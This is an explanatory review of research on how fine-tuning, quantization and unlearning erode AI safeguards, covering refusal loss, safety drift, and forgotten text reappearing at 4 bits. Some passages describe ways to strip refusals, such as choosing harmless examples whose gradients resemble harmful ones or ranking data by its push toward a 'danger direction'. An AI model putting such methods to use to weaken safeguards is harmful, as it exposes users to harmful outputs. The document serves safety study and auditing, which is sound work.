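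The averages may exaggerate the drift that matters for edits, because half of the prompts came from the tasks on which the models had just trained. When the researchers plotted GPT-J's activations separately for each kind of prompt, the fine-tuned models' activations formed a separate group on the task prompts, but were mixed together with those of the edited and original models on prompts about edited facts.

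A more informative comparison is between 20 edits that survived and 20 that did not. The surviving edits had originally moved the activations further, which fits the algebra. If the edited output in the Space Needle example were (0, 3), adding D would give (0.6, 2.4), and Paris would still score higher. The paper also reports that the lost edits pointed slightly more in the direction of fine-tuning, but the evidence it cites is that the curves for the surviving edits are higher, so the result could be the reverse.

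### Is AlphaEdit's null space a weak spot?

AlphaEdit's edits often decay more than MEMIT's, though not in every model. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because AlphaEdit projects its corrections onto null-space directions. They argue that the fine-tuning loss barely depends on these directions, so training can overwrite the edits with little effect on the loss. They do not test this hypothesis.

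The formula for a training step gives a reason to doubt that fine-tuning changes the matrix in the null space. If the fine-tuning inputs have no component there, each step exᵀ leaves the matrix unchanged in those directions. Changing it there would neither raise nor lower the training loss.

Something else would have to cause the changes inside the null space. Fine-tuning texts may use directions that the sampled Wikipedia facts do not. LoRA's first step is proportional to exᵀAᵀA, and because A starts out random, an input from outside the null space can change how the matrix acts on directions inside it. Adam, a standard training algorithm, also mixes directions because it rescales the step for each weight separately.

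The null space AlphaEdit uses is also usually only approximate. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), the matrix AlphaEdit computes it from usually has full rank, so the exact null space contains only zero. The same paper found that AlphaEdit disturbed old knowledge more as edits accumulated, and often more than MEMIT did. *FisherEdit* (2026) questions whether the projection is what preserves old knowledge, since AlphaEdit also penalises large updates. Writing the same facts with and without the projection, then fine-tuning both models in the same way, would test the hypothesis directly.

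### How curvature could erode refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as school mathematics, sometimes makes it much more likely to help with harmful requests instead of refusing them. This is puzzling because random changes to the weights would be unlikely to have that effect. Suppose that an eight-billion-weight model has 1,000 directions in which a small change would damage its safety. A random step would put only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into those directions, so fine-tuning would miss them almost completely if it moved the weights at random.

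Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that training starts out in a safe direction and then bends. Their argument starts with a measure of safety, the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's probabilities for those responses. The researchers then define an "Alignment Instability Condition", which has three parts:

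1. A few directions account for nearly all of F, so safety is sensitive to changes in those directions and indifferent to most others.
2. The gradient of the fine-tuning loss, g, initially has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The researchers call this curvature coupling and write its strength as γ.

After a short training time t, the change in the weights is

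Δθ = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + smaller terms

where H contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term misses the sensitive directions. The second does not, so movement in those directions grows with t². The damage grows with the square of that movement, and hence with t⁴.

Fine-tuning can damage safety even if it initially changes only weights that don't affect safety. Consider a model with two weights, x and y, which both start at zero. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy and the safety loss ½λy², so that only y affects safety. At the start, changing y doesn't affect the fine-tuning loss, so training increases only x. Once x is positive, increasing y lowers the fine-tuning loss too, so training also increases y. After time t, x is about t, y is about ct²/2, and the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

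The theorem gives a lower bound on damage early in training. It assumes infinitely small gradient steps, smooth functions and a model that begins with exactly the ideal safety behaviour, although an appendix weakens this last assumption. The paper's claim that degradation is "structurally inevitable" applies only to models and tasks that meet all three parts of the condition.

The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that may be as large as t³, which for small t is bigger than the t⁴ it is supposed to establish. Changing the two-weight example shows that the problem is real. If the safety loss is ½λ(y − cx²/2)², its curvature at the start is the same as before and the condition still holds. But the safest values of y now rise with x, training follows them almost exactly, and hardly any safety is lost. Another appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate during training, and its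 result requires the coupling to be stronger than the rotation. The main theorem needs a similar restriction.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights. Using 100 safe responses, they found that a few directions did dominate F in each block of the network. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated how much each weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, greater overlap was generally associated with more harmful answers, except for one dataset of 100 instructions that an algorithm selected by comparing gradients. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship.

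They did not measure how damage grows over time, and they judged that the curvature coupling would take too much compute to calculate. Their experiments therefore support the idea of sensitive directions but do not test the bending of the path or the fourth-power law. One result also suggests that the damage is not inevitable. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the three-billion-weight Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on mathematics problems.

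### Does the model still recognise harm?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed instead, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, that the model still detects that a request is harmful, but this no longer leads to a refusal. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into word scores and compared the scores of words that typically begin a refusal with those of words that typically begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

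The researchers then copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores, which they take as evidence that the final layer causes the failure. But almost no computation follows the final layer, so copying its output practically copies the answer, wherever in the network the damage occurred.

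Guo and colleagues' test with a fixed opening is better evidence. Making the fine-tuned model begin its reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry" reduced the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 59.6% to 2.1%, without changing the weights. In a version with less safety training, the share fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. The apology carries no information about which requests are harmful, so they conclude that the model must still have that information. However, any language model that has begun to apologise is likely to decline the request. Trying the same opening on harmless requests would show whether the model still distinguishes them from harmful ones.

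The study also weakens an older explanation, that fine-tuning undoes refusals because of a few unusual training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. One version of the model fulfilled 83% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 random instructions, and still fulfilled 54% after fine-tuning on the 100 instructions that conflicted least.

Broken routing may explain only the effects of light fine-tuning on harmless data. When Guo and colleagues used 5,000 examples, general knowledge declined as well, which they attribute to ordinary forgetting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that as few as ten harmful examples weakened the refusal-related activity inside Llama 3.1 8B, so fine-tuning had damaged more than the last step, from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

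### Drift towards harm

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed a "danger direction" by training a model on harmful answers and subtracting its original weights from the new ones. They computed a "safety direction" the same way, by training a model to prefer safe answers. They then fine-tuned three chat models on harmless instructions and measured how far the weights moved along each direction throughout training.

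In every case, the models moved steadily further along the danger directions, while their movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. In Qwen3-8B, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fastest drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. Wang and colleagues infer that a model can drift somewhat before its safety collapses. The late collapse resembles a fourth-power law, which starts slowly and then accelerates rapidly, but Llama 3.1's safety declined more evenly on one of the two datasets.

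The danger directions may capture more than danger. Wang and colleagues obtained them by training a model to imitate example answers, and they did the harmless fine-tuning the same way, but the safety direction came from a different kind of training. Some of the shared movement could therefore reflect learning to imitate answers. A direction taken from a second harmless dataset would be a useful control.

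Still, the directions help predict which training examples will weaken a model's refusals. The researchers scored each example by how much more it pushed the weights towards danger than towards safety. Qwen3-8B fulfilled 71% of harmful requests after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from one dataset, and under 3% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones.

### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

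Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues searched five Llama and Qwen models for a set of directions in the weights that was specific to safety, and did not find one (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025; published at ICLR 2026). With such a set, a developer could keep fine-tuning from changing the weights along those directions and lose nothing else.

One study compared each base model with its safer chat version and took the largest directions of weight change between them as the candidate safety subspace. Keeping only the part of a later update that lay in this subspace made harmful training more harmful than keeping an equally large random part, as expected, but it also made mathematics training more useful. These directions seem to strongly affect behaviour of any kind.

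Next they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the update that lay in the subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Finally, they compared the main directions of different updates. The update from harmful training overlapped more with the update from mathematics than with the one from the original safety training. This supports the suspicion that Wang and colleagues' danger directions partly capture the effects of fine-tuning in general.

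Other studies seem to contradict this. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) found that the gradients from different refusal examples lie in a narrow subspace, and *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports a similar concentration in LoRA's weights. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which removing a single direction from the activations nearly eliminated refusals in 13 models. It also describes later studies that found several directions or a more distributed pattern.

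Much of the conflict comes from treating "few directions" as if it meant "separate directions". Safety may depend on a small number of directions that the model also uses for mathematics. Guo and colleagues found that one direction per block accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science questions, so both were concentrated to some extent. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the largest directions of change, so they could have missed a small one that controls refusals. Their results count against filtering out large parts of an update, but they don't show that safety has no specific mechanism.

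### What each explanation predicts about repair

| Explanation | What a repair should need |
|---|---|
| The matrix or the key changed | A new correction, computed from the current matrix and the current key |
| Curvature bends training towards sensitive directions | Removal of the movement in those directions, and renewed protection whenever training resumes |
| Refusal no longer reaches the output | A few refusal examples, or a small change near the output |
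| Weights drift towards harm | A step back along the danger direction, or the removal of high-risk training examples |
| Safety shares its directions with other skills | Further safety training, because subtracting directions also removes useful skills |

A developer therefore can't always reuse the old correction for an edit. In the Space Needle example with the moved key, Ŵ is intact, so restoring it achieves nothing. The developer has to find the new key, (0.6, −0.8), and calculate a correction for it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) raises a similar possibility for refusals, since the layer that carries them may change during fine-tuning.

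The routing explanation best fits how few examples it takes to restore refusals. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to stop their models from fulfilling harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 instructions, and 50 examples after fine-tuning on 5,000. But this does not rule out the other explanations. If all refusal examples push the weights in nearly the same direction, as *Safety at One Shot* reports, a few could be enough even if fine-tuning had damaged the model's internal recognition of harm.

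It would be more informative to fine-tune the repaired model a second time. If curvature is the cause, a single repair leaves the mechanism in place, and refusals should erode again. If routing is the cause, there is no reason to expect refusals to hold up any better unless the repair also makes the path to the output less fragile.

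## Does safety training survive ordinary fine-tuning better than edits do?

Trained refusals do not reliably survive fine-tuning any better than edits do. In one comparison of 16 chat models fine-tuned on harmless data, the losses ranged from none to more than four fifths of a model's refusals. Other studies found models that became safer after fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will lose refusals, or that any loss will be a particular size.

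Xiangyu Qi and colleagues first reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned chat models on widely used instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which contain nothing malicious, and the models then complied with more harmful requests. They summarised the finding for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024).

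Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and models often improved on one test but got worse on another. The researchers conclude that testing the original model cannot replace testing the fine-tuned one.

### Sixteen fine-tuned models

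Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured these changes one subject at a time in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They wrote SafeTune, a software library that detects and repairs safety drift, a change in a model's measured safety after later adaptation. They used LoRA to fine-tune four chat models for one pass through a harmless dataset, then averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts. The table shows the change in that average in percentage points. The general instructions are the Dolly set.

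| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

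Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused less often than the model they came from, and the other refused just as often. Fine-tuning on general instructions lowered the refusal rate by 26 to 44 points, which removed roughly 40% to 55% of each model's original refusals. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered it by at most 5.6 points, which fits Springer and colleagues' finding that a Llama model was no more harmful after mathematics training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest changes may be noise.

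Fine-tuning on code had the least consistent effect. It cut Llama 3.2's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but left Qwen3's almost unchanged. A developer who saw only the Qwen3 result might reasonably have concluded that fine-tuning on code was safe.

### Why the task does not predict the loss

A label such as "code" or "customer support" leaves out most of what determines the outcome, including the starting model, as the table shows, and the individual training examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on them, more than 70% of attacks on the model succeeded, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Results with 100 random examples also vary, since Guo and colleagues had a model that fulfilled 83% of harmful requests after training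 on that many.

Details unrelated to the task can also matter. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned chat models of up to eight billion weights on 5,000 pairs of real customer support messages from a booking service. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, the share of strong refusals fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages still contained customers' personal data. The task was the same with or without that data, so two companies could train the same model for the same job and lose different amounts of safety.

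A developer can't always fix this by leaving out the risky examples, because they may also be the useful ones. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) measures bias and truthfulness instead of refusals. In its medical setting, most of the examples that improved the model's medical performance also pushed it in directions that affected bias and truthfulness. Selecting the data more carefully reduced these side effects but gave up some medical accuracy. In another setting, training on code improved a model's Python but increased its stereotype bias. Fine-tuning made the bias and truthfulness measures worse in three of the paper's four settings and better in the fourth.

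### Medical and financial models

The most evidence comes from medical fine-tuning, and the results conflict. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a common set of harmful prompts, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its score on medical exam questions held steady, so checking only that score would have missed the drop.

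*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) found no such general decline. Nakao and Takemoto had 72 language models plan the actions of a robot in a simulated hospital room and gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. A judge model (a model that grades other models' answers) decided whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

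Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general ones, and seven of these had fewer violations than their general counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The MedGemma model with 4 billion weights was less safe than its counterpart, but the one with 27 billion was safer.

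This is good evidence that medical fine-tuning has no uniform effect, but weaker evidence that it does little harm, because many of the study's open-weight models had few refusals to lose in this setting. The median violation rate among those models, including the medical ones, was 73%.

A medical model can also keep its refusals and still be easy to attack. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* reports on a medical version of Llama 2 that refused all 100 plain requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts. But an automated attack that searches for wording to make a model comply succeeded 31% of the time. The medical training caused this weakness only if the original Llama 2 withstands the same attack better. Refusal rates also vary widely between medical models, since the medical version of Llama 3.1 in the SafeTune study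 refused only 22% of AdvBench prompts.

A safe medical model must not only refuse harmful requests but also stick to a correct judgement when a patient contradicts the evidence, for example by denying that they drink when blood tests point to alcohol damage. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. A medically fine-tuned Qwen3 abandoned 14 of its 28 correct judgements (50%), while the original model abandoned 27%. The researchers blame the fine-tuning, and they may be right, but with about 30 cases per model the gap could be due to chance. Their significance test doesn't settle this because it compares each model with itself before and after the contradiction, not the two models with each other.

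Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on prompts about discriminatory lending, the share of answers that used justifications such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%.

They also describe a collapse to zero refusals on the lending prompts, which overstates the change, since the original model had refused only 8.3% of them. All the percentages for these prompts are multiples of 1/24. If there were 24 prompts, refusals fell from two to none, while biased answers rose from 16 to 23. The rise in biased answers is the more convincing result, and bias is what a lender would most need to check for.

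### A change that English tests miss

Most of these tests were in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the language of the training data matters when its content stays the same. They translated 1,000 harmless examples from English into eight other languages and used them to fine-tune six small chat models. Repeated runs and different settings produced 357 models, which they tested on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of the fine-tuning.

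Fine-tuning the four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 in English barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests in English, but fine-tuning it in Portuguese made it comply with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. Its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages, so a developer who tested only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer.

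The fourfold increase is the extreme case, and it started from a low rate, because models usually complied less in other languages than in English before fine-tuning. Among the other models, compliance often doubled in the smaller Gemma 3 but fell in the smallest Qwen3 for every training language except Chinese. That fall is probably not an improvement, because the model also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests it had become worse in general.

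In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) found a similar blind spot in Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights. They trained it on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. Afterward, a judge model flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2%, with no clear change in English. Native speakers who read the answers confirmed a rise, though a smaller one. The rise was just as large without the Korean training examples, so testing only the languages in the training data would not be enough either.

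They also added random changes to the model's weights that were as large as those from fine-tuning, and the flagged share in Korean stayed about the same. This supports the argument that random changes almost always miss the directions that matter for safety.

### When safety holds up or improves

The strongest evidence against a general decline in safety comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argue that many safety researchers choose training settings arbitrarily, whereas real developers train until the model is good at its task. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models on five harmless datasets for five passes through the data, and tested them after each pass with 1,840 harmful prompts.

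The share of harmful answers generally rose in the first and second epochs, then fell. By the last epoch, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than at the start. The two eight-billion-parameter models were back near their original levels, and the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 was safer than before.

The next table shows the share of harmful answers from the version of each model that was most accurate at its new task, the version a developer would probably use.

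| Model | Original | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Eleven of the 16 versions were still more harmful than the original, but eight of these were worse by less than three points. The two largest increases are probably not real. Multiple-choice training taught the Qwen3 models to reply with a single letter. They replied to harmful requests the same way, and the judge model labelled many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The yes/no dataset has a similar problem, so the fall to 5.2% is not good evidence of an improvement. That leaves training on mathematics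 and science with reasoning, which did make the four-billion-weight Qwen3 model much safer by this measure. That model also had the most room to improve, since more than a quarter of its answers were originally harmful.

In SafeTune, the same Qwen3 model refused 4.6 points less often after mathematics training. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above. A model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it, for instance by explaining the risks, so refusals and harmful answers can both become rarer.

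The number of epochs may explain more of the difference. Seth and colleagues trained for a single epoch, which is about when Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the most harm. Hawkins and colleagues report their one-epoch models in most detail because the effects were most acute there. When Nikkumbh and colleagues halved the number of epochs, the result rose by 4.8 points in English, where full training had produced no clear change. The SafeTune table may therefore show models near their worst.

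Relying on longer training as a remedy would be risky, though, because nobody has explained the recovery yet and the smallest model was still more harmful after five epochs than before fine-tuning.

Another objection is that researchers cause the damage themselves by training too aggressively. *Rethinking safety in LLM fine-tuning* (2025) argues this, according to a summary in Promptfoo's *Optimization-Induced Safety Degradation* (2025). Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca with standard settings raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 1% to about 16%. The paper attributes the increase to high learning rates and small batches, which let the weights move too far from a region where the model is safe. It recommends smaller steps, larger batches and averaging the weights during training.

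Some other evidence fits this explanation. When Nikkumbh and colleagues applied only a quarter of the weight change from fine-tuning, the rise in flagged Korean answers shrank from 12.7 points to 4.0. Smaller changes did not eliminate the damage, however. Hawkins and colleagues still found drift when they tried a gentler version of LoRA, with a quarter of the usual scaling.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) provides a harder test, because its training was meant to make models safer. The researchers trained smaller models on another model's responses to help them resist attacks in many languages. Attacks succeeded more often afterwards, and none of the learning rates they tried improved safety overall. Attack success rose by about 8% in Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and 7% in Gemma 3 with 12 billion, so the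 problem was not limited to very small models. In Qwen3 with 14 billion, it rose by less than 1%.

All this evidence refutes the claim that fine-tuning always makes a model less safe. The case for testing again still holds, and is in one respect stronger, because the effect can range from an improvement in safety to a near-total loss of it, and a developer has to measure to find out which occurred. If fine-tuning always removed a fifth of a model's refusals, a developer could plan for the loss without measuring it.

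Developers would have a better reason to test less if a training recipe preserved safety across many models, datasets and languages, because they could then rely on tests of the recipe. Mathematics training comes closest so far, with small losses in safety in all four SafeTune models. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that mathematics training made Llama 3.1 safer on one set of prompts and less safe on another.

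### Comparing refusals with edits

No study seems to have put trained refusals and edits through the same fine-tuning and measured both on one scale. A crude comparison of the share each loses shows neither to be clearly more durable. LoRA removed between 22% and 45% of the efficacy of fact edits on the zsRE questions, depending on the model. In SafeTune's 16 models, LoRA removed an average of 31% of refusals, ranging from 0% to 83%.

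However, these percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Studies of edits use an unedited model as a control. The equivalent control for refusals is a copy that never had safety training, fine-tuned on the same data. Llama 3.2 still refused 13.6% of harmful requests after training on code. If a copy without safety training would refuse 10%, only 3.6 percentage points would be due to safety training, and the loss would be closer to 95% than to 83%.

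The fine-tuning data also differed. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models mostly on multiple-choice questions, while in SafeTune, refusals declined most after fine-tuning on code and general instructions. Edits might survive better than refusals on one kind of data and worse on the other.

Glass and colleagues' experiment comes closest to connecting the research on edits with the research on safety training, because it used an edit to change refusals, although the edit removed them. Fine-tuning on general instructions raised the edited models' refusal rate from 6% to 61%. In the SafeTune study, fine-tuning on general instructions lowered the average refusal rate of four safety-trained models from about 74% to 38%. Ordinary instruction data may move a model towards a middling refusal rate, whether an edit or safety training set its starting rate. This is only a guess, because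 the two studies used different models and datasets, but it would explain why neither kind of safeguard has a consistent advantage.

Safety training may survive longer fine-tuning better than edits do. In Wen and Zhang's experiments, the model kept losing edited facts as training continued. Several of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models became more harmful at first and then recovered, without any safety examples in the new data. If that recovery is common, it is best to test refusals after the last epoch, since a test halfway through could show a loss that further training would reverse. With edits, an early test is more likely to miss later losses.

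## Do compression, merging and unlearning raise the same problem?

Compression, merging and unlearning can each undo an earlier safeguard, though none always does. The argument for checking a model after every adaptation step therefore extends beyond fine-tuning, but the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

### Why rounding can undo a change

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. A model trained with 16 bits per weight may have only 8 or 4 when people use it. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. The spacing is the largest weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits.

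Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. The step is then 0.8/128 = 0.00625 with 8 bits and 0.8/8 = 0.1 with 4 bits. Now suppose a developer trains the model to forget something, which moves one of its weights from 0.42 to 0.44.

| Storage | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 8 bits | 0.41875 | 0.4375 |
| 4 bits | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Storing the weight in 4 bits erases the change. If this happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is nearly identical to a compressed copy of the original and contains the same knowledge as the original.

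Some small changes do survive rounding. A move from 0.44 to 0.46 crosses the midpoint at 0.45, so the stored value changes from 0.4 to 0.5. If the weights are evenly spread, a change of 0.02 crosses a midpoint about one time in five. *Forgetting Only What Matters*, a 2026 paper, proposes measuring the fraction of edited weights that still differ from the original after rounding. A developer can calculate this without running any prompts, but it doesn't show whether the surviving changes are the ones that matter.

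### Forgotten text that returns at 4 bits

Rounding is a particular threat to unlearning, which tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as a copyrighted book or someone's private details. Developers want the model to keep everything else it knows, so their training usually changes the weights very little.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods included a constraint to protect the model's other knowledge. With these four, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantization to 8 bits changed little.

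In one of the clearest cases, the researchers gave the model the opening of a passage from the novels and scored how closely its continuation matched the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row is a control. A model that had not trained on the novels did not begin to recite them after quantization, so the recovered text must have come from knowledge still in the unlearned model. The paper reports that the unlearned model recovered to 89%, which is its score of 75.6 divided by the quantized original's 85.3. Measured against the original before quantization, the recovery is 76%. Another table in the paper gives the unlearned model's full-precision score as 23.8 instead of 13.0, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

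*DurableUn* (2026) found the same difference between 8-bit and 4-bit quantization with seven methods and a different set of forgotten facts. No forgotten material returned at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the score on that material rose from 0.008 to 0.151 for the model that had forgotten most thoroughly. These results come from simulated quantization and a single random seed.

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026), which set out to fix the problem and tested the same six methods on the same two collections of text. With the method in the table above, the model's recitation score for the novels fell from 99.7 to 0 and stayed at 0 after 4-bit quantization. The same model's score for the knowledge it was meant to keep dropped from 62.1 to 44.1. Quantization did not increase recitation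 for any of the four constrained methods on either collection. The paper's abstract still warns that quantized models revert to their old behaviour, but its results do not show this.

The two teams' results may differ because they trained with different settings, since a larger weight change is more likely to survive rounding. Some of Abitante and colleagues' models had also forgotten so little that there was almost nothing to recover, but that can't explain the result for the novels.

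Other recent work also limits the finding. *KUDA* (2026) introduces an unlearning method that alters a model's internal representations, and reports no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge after quantization to 4 or 8 bits. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) covers 150 unlearned models, many of which scored lower on some measures of recall after 4-bit quantization, which suggests that rounding can damage forgotten knowledge as well as expose it.

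### Refusals that returned at 8 bits

Quantizing a model to 8 bits is not always safe, as a commercial example shows. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 to remove censorship that matched the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Perplexity tested the fine-tuned model on a fixed set of questions and found it free of political censorship.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for refusals without a fixed list of topics. Their program got a model to name sensitive topics, then queried it about each one separately. The 8-bit version of Perplexity's model refused ten groups of topics that the unquantized version answered, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, the Chinese political system and COVID-19. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the unquantized model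 described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and replied that it could not answer.

The researchers saw similar refusals in Perplexity's public service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running the quantized version, although the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

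Rager and colleagues did not establish why 8 bits were too few. One possibility is that the step size depends on the largest weight in each group, so a single outlier can make the rounding coarser for the others. If the largest weight in the earlier example were 12.8 instead of 0.8, the 8-bit step would be 0.1, the same as the original 4-bit step.

The evidence on how compression affects refusals of harmful requests is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds the results inconclusive for models quantized after training. Methods that simulate quantization during training tended to weaken safety. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), compression can also make a model refuse more.

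Ordinary quality checks may miss such changes. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* that quantized models could still predict text well after losing much of their safety training.

### When the order of the steps matters

A developer may need to correct some of a model's facts, remove dangerous knowledge and compress the model. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of such steps, mostly on Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They edited 50 facts at a time and scored from 0 to 1 how well the model's answers matched the intended ones. They tested unlearning with multiple-choice questions about biological and cyber hazards. The original model answered 58% of these correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

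The table shows some of the results. Pruning is a form of compression that sets some weights to zero. GPTQ and AWQ are quantization methods. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal response to hazardous topics. Gradient difference trains the model away from hazardous text while training it on ordinary text.

| Steps A and B | Score | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|
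| MEMIT edits, pruning of 25% | Edit success | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| LoRA edits, 4-bit GPTQ | Edit success | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| LoRA edits, 4-bit AWQ | Edit success | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT edits, gradient difference | Edit success | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| MEMIT edits, RMU | Edit success | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| RMU, 4-bit GPTQ | Hazard questions (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Order can clearly matter, but the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. When the researchers pruned 35% of the weights instead of 25%, the edits scored 0.85 in one order and 0.86 in the other. More pruning should not do less damage, so the 0.70 at 25% may be a fluke. Order made almost no difference in the two other models they tested, Mistral and Yi.

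The results also don't support a general rule for ordering the steps. The main text recommends unlearning before compression, while an appendix recommends compressing first, then unlearning, then editing. Yet in the appendix's tests of all three steps, models edited first had edit scores at least as high as those edited last. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which uses a different unlearning method, found a slight advantage in unlearning after quantization. A developer therefore can't predict the outcome from the order of the steps without also knowing the methods.

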